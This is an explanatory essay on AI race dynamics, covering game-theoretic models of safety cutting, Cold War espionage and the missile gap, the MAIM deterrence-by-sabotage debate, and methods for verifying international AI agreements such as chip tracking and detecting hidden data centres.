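The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is d/e, capped at 1, so it has no reason to choose a lower one. The paper gives the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If espionage halves the lead to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader would reach complete safety only with a lead of at least 0.5.

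A lead of 0.2 equals the advantage a team would gain by skipping a fifth of all possible precautions. Nobody knows how many months of AI progress that represents, so the percentages illustrate the reasoning and are not forecasts.

### How luck changes the result

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a race between two states in which a higher score only improves the chance of winning:

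P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × A's lead in score))

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.2 in score wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck matters less and the result approaches the same d/e formula.

Luck makes it less rewarding to cut safety. Consider two states that know they have exactly equal capabilities. Without luck, neither can afford any precautions, so disaster is certain. With luck, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by about 0.01 × m/4. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. But it had an even chance of winning anyway, so the cut also costs it 0.01 × 1/2 in extra risk. The gain and the cost balance when:

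s = 2 ÷ (m × e), up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.5, two equal states choose a safety level of 0.4 if m is 10, and complete safety if m is 4 or less. Luck also makes losing part of a lead less dangerous. If m is 10, halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from about 51% to 58% with luck, and from 60% to 80% without it.

Full information can be safer than each state knowing only its own capability. In an example with high enmity (0.9) and a µ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that full information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety when they learn they are close. As luck becomes more important, close rivals soon cut safety less because doing so gains them little. Weak states that don't know their rivals' capabilities are slower to change.

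Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and low when researchers are still looking for a method that works. Frontier developers mostly improve known methods with more compute, which suggests a high value. But DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less compute than its rivals, so a lead in resources doesn't guarantee a win.

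The modeled race also becomes more dangerous if the loser can cause a disaster too, because each state then bears less of the risk from its own carelessness. This assumption may be more realistic for AI, since a developer in second place could still release a dangerous AI system.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's production of long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4 and had learned that its estimates were wrong. Better information might have prevented the rush, but the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, even though it knew by then that it had been ahead. Information can also speed up a race, as when the satellite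 Sputnik showed the Americans that they were close behind. The cases are mostly about how fast states built technology rather than how much safety they gave up.

### What people do when they can see a rival

People may not behave as game theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a race of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

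The experiment did not confirm its preregistered hypotheses. Players were no less likely to choose unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. A later analysis of 338 players found that they more often chose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was less certain.

This is some evidence that seeing a rival cut corners encourages people to do the same. But all the players could see their opponents' choices, so the experiment can't show whether hiding those choices would have been safer. The players also risked only their own winnings, while the disaster in the models harms everyone.

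### Seeing a rival slow down

In the models so far, each side chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the other does. Information can be more useful in a longer race, where one side might slow down if it could see the other slowing down.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Further development could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither continues past a certain point. But if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops may give its rival a long time to pull ahead, so both may keep going until disaster strikes.

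Faster monitoring doesn't always help. If the firms trust each other only moderately, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. A modest improvement in monitoring makes waiting more attractive, so it can rule out an outcome in which both firms would have stopped immediately. Much faster monitoring can make that outcome possible again.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider firms that can slow down while safety research catches up, then speed up again. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release. Suppose two firms agree to work at half speed, but one secretly works at full speed. After three months, which is roughly how long Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model before the public did, the cheating firm would be about six weeks of full-speed work ahead. After a year, it would be six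 months ahead.

Spying provides only some of the information rivals need to hold back. To slow down, a firm needs to expect that its rival will notice, and it can't count on a spy it doesn't know about. A single theft of files also shows where a project stood that day, but not whether it has since sped up. Monitoring that both sides openly agree to could deal with both problems.

Even with perfect information about a rival, a developer would still have reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies two causes of haste besides competition: developers value early rewards more than later ones, and they don't bear all the risk they create.

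### Three effects of spying

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a historical study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to argue that espionage probably increases the risk from AI. Spying reveals how far rivals have got, shrinks the leader's advantage and makes the two sides more hostile.

Revealing positions can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.8, and each team knows only its own capability. In the model without luck, the leader's safety is 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 0.53, so the chance of disaster is 47%. If both teams then learn through spying that the follower's capability is 0.6, the lead is 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If they learn instead that it is only 0.3, the leader can choose complete safety without falling behind, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

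Smaller leads and greater hostility both make this model more dangerous, as the table shows for two teams that already know each other's positions.

| Effect of spying | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The lead halves | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Hostility rises | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 88% |

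In other models, a smaller lead isn't always more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) consider when states would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. According to the study of nuclear espionage, they find that a state far behind a bitter enemy may take extreme risks because it has no other way to win. If theft narrowed the gap, that state might be more careful.

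The leader could also share some of its knowledge deliberately. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Whether the pact works depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. Spying could undermine it, because a laggard that can steal the discoveries has less reason to give up the technology in exchange for them.

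The evidence is mixed on whether discovering a rival's spies increases hostility. The discovery in 1946 that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had spied for the Soviet Union may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. But one commenter on the study argues that governments expect rivals to spy and that their anger is mostly ritual. The author replies that discovering an unsuspected spy in an especially sensitive job probably does increase hostility.

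The same discussion identifies a problem with relying on secrecy to make the leader feel safe. A project can relax only if it knows it is ahead, and without information it may cautiously assume that its rival is just as advanced. The solution proposed there is for rivals to know each other's general capabilities while keeping their techniques secret. The leader would then know the size of its lead, and theft of techniques could only shrink it.

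### What Soviet spies gained from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how these effects can work. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of its employees but took about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, described ways to separate the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. Others supplied plans of a uranium plant, a part of a bomb's trigger and a tiny sample of uranium.

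The most useful item was the design of the plutonium bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core and start a chain reaction. The Soviet Union received the design from two separate spies, so its scientists had less reason to fear that it was American disinformation. They copied it for their first bomb, which they tested on 29 August 1949.

The design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore. The Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply, but the poorer ore available to the Soviets was good enough for making plutonium. Export controls on AI chips could fail in a similar way if a stolen method let a developer do more with fewer chips.

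Historians disagree about how much time spies saved the Soviet bomb project. David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies that they saved two or three years. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of one or two years. Michael Gordin thinks it is unclear whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously, but he agrees that the information removed a lot of uncertainty.

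Greater certainty could also have influenced Soviet foreign policy. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but in 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that without spying the Korean War might have started later or not at all. This is speculative, because much else happened in those two years, including the communist victory in China.

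### What the Americans knew and what they published

During the Second World War, the Americans knew little about how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to begin atomic research, later said he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. This supports the view that better information can prevent a race. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the Manhattan Project continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

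The Americans also knew less about the Soviet project than the Soviets knew about the American one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had concentrated more on preventing leaks than on finding disloyal staff. In the late 1940s, neither he nor the critics who thought he had published too much knew how much Soviet spies had taken. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

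Groves published the Smyth Report, the US government's official account of the Manhattan Project, on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Some officials supported publication because they believed citizens of a democracy should know about such an important weapon, and others because they expected the Soviet Union to learn most of the contents anyway. The report also drew a clear line between what former employees could discuss and what they had to keep secret. Without that line, tens of thousands of them might have revealed much more to journalists.

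Groves thought the most advanced technical details were the secrets worth protecting. His critics argued that even a general outline would save the Soviet Union time, and Gordin thinks they were more right than wrong. Soviet engineers used the report as an introduction to the subject and a checklist of problems to solve, and filled some of its gaps with stolen material. The report was meant to reveal only what the Americans had achieved, but it also helped a rival do the same.

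### Where the comparison fails

The atomic bomb is a poor test of the claim that a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. The Americans took their biggest risk in July 1945, when they tested the first bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, though calculations had shown this to be very unlikely. The Americans were not racing the Soviet Union at the time and didn't know how much its spies had taken, so Soviet spying can't have made them hurry.

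The Soviet Union kept working after the United States built the first atomic bomb and had its own four years later, whereas in simple models of a race, the loser stops. A frontier AI developer that came second would probably also continue. Stolen model weights may be outdated within months, much sooner than a stolen bomb design, which stayed useful for years.

Spying might have made the Soviet project safer in some ways, because a design that others had tested was less likely to fail. Similarly, stolen AI research could include safety methods as well as ways to improve performance. None of the models here includes this possibility, or what a losing side might do besides cutting safety, such as sabotaging the leader or starting a war.

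### Is a lead worth having if a rival can steal it?

A country has less reason to race for a lead that a rival can easily steal. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the view that a country should race to build AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. The paper illustrates that view with the following payoffs for country A.

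| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 2 |

A does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get a payoff of 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

Now suppose that a country racing alone has a probability p of losing its lead to theft, and that it then gets 2, as if both had raced. Its expected payoff is:

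4 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 4 − 2p

If p is greater than 1/2, this is less than 3, so A should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Racing is still the better response to a rival that races. Theft therefore removes the incentive to race alone but not the fear that the rival will race, so trust and monitoring become more important.

*The Manhattan Trap*, which warns of the theft of AI models, concludes that restraint by all sides would be in every state's interest. If a rival could steal and run each new model three months after it was finished, the leader would have sole use of that model for only three months, no matter how quickly it had built it.

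Supporters of racing can reply that the leader could improve its security. A thief would also need enough chips to use the stolen model widely, and the United States has far more than China. Even a three-month lead might be decisive if AI greatly accelerated AI research in that time. These replies are strongest for a developer that can protect its weights and methods against a leading intelligence service, which no company has yet shown it can do.

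Theft could also make an existing race worse. The scenario *AI 2027*, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses as an example, describes a sprint to copy and scale up a stolen model. A leader that discovered the theft could slow down and seek an agreement, or spend less time on safety to recover its lead. In the d/e model, the leader would cut safety because it has no way to negotiate.

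## Can deterrence by sabotage work if progress is hard to see?

A state that fears losing an AI race can sabotage the leader's project, a move the race models leave out. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could stop states from trying to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

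### The argument for MAIM

The argument has five steps:

1. A state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, will either gain overwhelming power or lose control of the AI.
2. Both outcomes threaten the survival of other states, so they will not sit and wait.
3. They can find out about the project in time and tell it apart from ordinary AI work.
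4. They can disable it.
5. The state that was planning the project knows all this and holds back.

For deterrence by sabotage to work, rivals have to notice a project before it succeeds, and the state planning it has to believe that they will. A state that expects to keep its project secret has little reason to hold back.

The main warning sign that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

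Rivals could respond in stages, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an escalation ladder. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. They could then openly hack data centres or power plants, fire missiles at them, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that missiles would probably be unnecessary and that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let a rival spy on most AI companies. A state could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long.

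They also propose ways to keep the standoff stable. Rivals should discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Rivals should also build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Inspections would help states avoid attacking centres that only serve customers. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules.

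### Could rivals see enough?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could watch each other well enough for MAIM to work. He raised four objections in August 2025 in AI Frontiers, a publication that Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to him and other critics the following month in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Arnold first argues that chips, compute and data centres may be poor guides to progress, as the surprise over DeepSeek's R1 suggests. He wants states to also track new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly answer this point. A defender of MAIM could say that a recursion would need a great many chips whatever the methods, and Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between compute and benchmark performance. However, thousands of AI systems doing research would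 look much like a busy chatbot service from outside, so a state would probably need evidence from inside the company to tell them apart.

Progress might also be too sudden to respond to. Arnold mentions a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. A state that thought its rival was close might attack without waiting for better evidence, and the rival might attack first because it expected this. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. That is long enough to respond if information travels quickly. But if research ran at ten times its normal speed, a report that took six weeks to reach a country's leaders would miss more than a year's worth of normal progress.

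Arnold's third concern is the number of places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, some at several sites, and there are more in Europe. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. If developers later need less hardware, Hendrycks and colleagues would turn to AI-assisted inspections, but Arnold objects that the tools for them do not yet exist.

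Finally, spying could raise tensions. A spy who can see how far a project has progressed may also be able to steal its methods, and the state that catches the spy can't be sure which was the aim. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology anyway because it is their job. They see poor information as a danger of any race to superintelligence, one that MAIM's inspections and talks would reduce. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM causes the spying. But under MAIM a spy's report could lead to an attack, so each side has a stronger reason to catch or mislead the other's spies.

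Good security also makes AI projects harder for rivals to watch. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that supporters of MAIM may not want developers to reach the highest security level, because rivals could then see and hack their projects less easily. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to keep model weights away from terrorists. Together, these aims suggest a target of about SL3 on RAND's scale, which should stop a crime syndicate but not a leading intelligence service. A company would find it hard to explain to its investors why it had stopped at that level.

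### Would the threat deter anyone?

Other critics doubt that the threat would work even if states could see each other's projects. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rival destroys it. The state might therefore continue, since that would give it at least some chance of success.

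Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The state running the project would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres, and it might choose a less alarming method than a recursion. If it still refused to negotiate after several minor attacks, its rivals would know it was hostile, and they could threaten something worse.

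In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the American research institute MIRI, David Abecassis doubts that such attacks would cause more than delays. He notes that developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier copy of a model if someone tampers with it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued at a slower pace. He thinks a state would have to threaten wider punishment to deter a determined rival, which would be far more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect MAIM to slow AI progress without permanently stopping it.

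A state might also be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threat. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that in 2018 the United States suggested it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

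Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, could not threaten a nuclear response. In an earlier case that is less encouraging for MAIM, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Wildeford and Delaney also think MAIM lacks clear red lines, meaning thresholds that would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a state could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. However, everyone would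 notice a grid failure. A vague threshold is harder to enforce when rivals also have to guess whether a state's AI progress has crossed it.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Spies could provide the first evidence, and talks could then refine the rules, but this again depends on how much spies can see. Abecassis would draw red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor, but red lines this early would also delay some of AI's benefits.

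Delaney later put rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's guesses, and he treats the steps as largely independent, though he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected strong retaliation.

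### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose that 5% of suspicious AI projects are real bids for dominance. An intelligence agency flags 80% of the real ones and, by mistake, 10% of the others. To keep the numbers whole, imagine 2,000 suspicious projects, far more than exist. The agency would flag 80 of the 100 real bids and 190 of the 1,900 harmless projects, so the chance that a flagged project is real would be:

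80 ÷ (80 + 190) ≈ 30%

Most of the alarms are false because harmless projects far outnumber real bids. The table shows what happens if one thing changes.

| Change | Real bids flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Chance that a flag is right | Real bids missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 190 | 30% | 20 |
| The agency flags 95% of real bids | 95 | 190 | 33% | 5 |
| The agency flags only 1% of harmless projects | 80 | 19 | 81% | 20 |
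| Two independent sources must agree | 64 | 19 | 77% | 36 |
| Only 1% of projects are real bids | 16 | 198 | 7% | 4 |

Catching more real bids barely makes an alarm more reliable. Ruling out innocent explanations helps much more, for example through an inspection that confirms a data centre is serving customers. Waiting for a second source also removes most false alarms, but the agency then misses 36 real bids instead of 20. The benefit would be smaller if the same large chip purchase misled both sources.

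Arnold gives an example of each kind of error. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials might wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead. They would sabotage the project, and China might retaliate. Alternatively, American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China could become dominant before anyone reacted.

A state that weighed up these errors, and was sure its attack would work, would attack if:

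p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the project is a real bid, L is the harm from letting a real bid succeed, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. With p at 30%, the state would attack if it thought L was more than about 3.4 times C, and seven in ten of its attacks would hit harmless projects. If it thought L was more than about 87 times C, it would even attack suspicious projects that its agency had not flagged, because about 1.2% of those would be real bids.

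If leaders believe their country's survival is at stake, as MAIM assumes, L is very large. This makes their threats more believable, but it also makes the leaders more likely to act on weak evidence. The escalation ladder partly solves this problem because a state can begin with quiet sabotage and keep gathering information. But quiet sabotage also has fewer drawbacks for the state using it, so a state might use it against many harmless projects.

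### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. American U-2 spy planes flew over the country from 1956 until the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, but they photographed only parts of it. Analysts who found few missiles in the photographs could not rule out that there were more elsewhere, so they relied heavily on estimates of how many the Soviet Union could build, which were far higher than the number it had built.

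Politics made the mistake harder to correct. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he did not want to reveal the secret flights that gave him reason to.

Satellites largely settled the question. The first successful photographs came back in August 1960, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 missile launchers. AI analysts have no equivalent, because satellites can't photograph what a model can do. They may end up judging what a rival has built from what it could build, as missile analysts did before the satellites.

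An overestimate would also be more dangerous under MAIM than it was during the Cold War. Americans who believed in the missile gap had good reason not to attack, because they expected Soviet missiles in return. A state that overestimates a rival's unfinished AI project has a reason to attack quickly.

### Reasons to hide progress and reasons to exaggerate it

Khrushchev had reason to exaggerate Soviet missile production, because weapons deter an enemy only if the enemy believes in them. An unfinished AI project can't deter anyone, so a state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress. Arnold thinks AI could help China pretend more convincingly that it is behind. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could resist MAIM partly by making its own progress hard to judge.

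The incentive to hide progress may reverse once the project is finished. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. It would then want its rival to know that it had succeeded. A state that had not yet succeeded might also claim that it had, to try to deter an attack.

Hiding and boasting can make an alarm equally unreliable but lead to different mistakes. In the example above, suppose hiding reduces the share of real bids that the agency flags from 80% to 40%. It would flag 40 real bids and 190 harmless projects, so about 17% of its alarms would be right. Suppose instead that nobody hides, but boasting leads the agency to flag 20% of harmless projects rather than 10%. It would flag 80 real bids and 380 harmless projects, so again about 17% of its alarms would be right. Hiding triples the number of real bids missed, from 20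 to 60, while boasting doubles the number of false alarms.

Rivals eventually learn to discount what they hear. If a state has pretended to be behind before, its rival may not believe it when it really is behind. The rival may also ignore a real breakthrough if the state's companies constantly announce breakthroughs. Exposing a bluff can cause trouble too. In October 1961 the United States publicly showed that it was ahead in nuclear weapons, despite Soviet boasts. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for this weakness.

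### Making an attack less tempting

Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks less useful than threaten to carry them out. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, with no single moment when a state must attack or lose. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would support the promise with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and stronger protection for society against AI-related threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also seek to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

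If attacks could do little damage, leaders would have less reason to act on a doubtful alarm. But Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each country would see less of the other's progress. Partial protection could also be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles might be the only threat left.

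A leading state could also try to convince its rival that it would not abuse its power. In the game-theoretic model in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the leader signals restraint, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. The leader might accept an immediate loss, or commit itself in a way that would harm it later if it broke its promise. A signal is convincing only if a state that planned to dominate others would be less willing to send it.

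Delaney doubts that promises about the future would be very credible, because a state that had gained overwhelming power could ignore the usual penalties for breaking them. He suggests that the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a system without that safeguard. China would then have to check that the systems worked this way.

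Trust would be hardest to maintain in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney thinks an attack on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun. In September 2026, after talks with China, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. Officials could use it to ask about a suspicious project before acting, but they would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

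## Could a state hide a large AI project?

A state could probably hide a small AI site from its treaty partners, but hiding one as large as those that train frontier models today would be much harder. An agreement to limit AI training needs verification, meaning checks that each party keeps to it. These checks have to cover both secret sites and forbidden work at known sites.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres and groups them by the access they need. National technical means, a state's own intelligence tools such as satellites and intercepts, need little or no help from the suspected state. Other methods need that state's permission or special rules for hardware. The table lists what a state would have to hide and how others might notice it.

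| What the state has to hide | How others might notice | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records; diverted shipments | Smuggling; stocks that predate the agreement |
| Power | Electricity records; power lines | Other businesses also draw steady power |
| Heat | Cooling equipment; thermal images | Small sites use ordinary air conditioning |
| Buildings | Satellite images of construction | Small sites look like other buildings |
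| Data traffic | Links between sites | Ordinary services also send a lot of data |
| Staff | Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | Small sites need few people |
| Money | Payments to suppliers; trade records | State budgets can be secret |

Researchers disappearing from public view can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb.

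### Undeclared chips

A state that plans to cheat may have to collect its chips before the agreement begins. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore argues that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, or halt production if they could not. Chips already sold are harder to find.

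Koopmanschap and Barten use public data on 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If the chips were all H100s, they would draw about 1.4 gigawatts, more than any single data centre in operation in November 2026. A state could hardly run them all in one place unnoticed.

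Large numbers of chips can go missing even when a powerful government is looking for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000, less than half of the middle estimate.

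Trade records reveal even less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 660,000 chips would cost about $20 billion, or roughly 1,500 times as much. C4ADS looked at only some of the routes. Smugglers also work for profit, so a state building a secret stock might do better or worse than they did.

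The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips if they agreed to regulate AI together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the group's proposal for such an agreement. The estimate is much higher than the share of chips with known owners in public data, partly because the plan assumes that both governments use the chip companies' customer records and send inspectors. The blog's author helped write the plan, so the post is not an independent check on the estimate.

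### How small is too small to find?

Cooling equipment can reveal smaller AI sites as well as the largest ones, but only down to a certain size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small, so a tower on one would stand out. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, shows how this clue disappears as sites get smaller.

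| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual for the building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The researcher Joshua Clymer tested whether software could recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW limit on this one small study. They note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that the study did not test deliberately hidden sites. They think nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried hard to hide it, though hiding one at the upper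 end would be difficult.

Electricity records could help reveal a hidden AI site because AI sites draw a steady load day and night, whereas most businesses use less at night. But some factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so an analyst who searched only for large, steady loads would have to investigate many sites unrelated to AI. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW.

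A state could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. It therefore proposes checking off-grid generators too. It also recommends using spies, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors, none of which depend on how a site gets its power.

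### A test case on the seabed

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a state could hide an AI data centre under the sea. The site it considers, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would need 150–200 MW and about 75 to 100 sealed capsules. Microsoft's largest underwater test, which ended in 2020, drew 0.24 MW.

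Once the site was running, outsiders would struggle to find it. At the depth of today's commercial underwater data centres, about 35 metres, currents in most coastal waters would spread the heat too thinly for satellites to detect. The electrical transformers would hum at a steady pitch, but by the study's rough estimate a listening device would have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick it up, which is inside the 22 km of territorial sea that a coastal state controls. Ships and wind farms hum at the same pitch, so even a clear recording would not prove that the source was a data centre.

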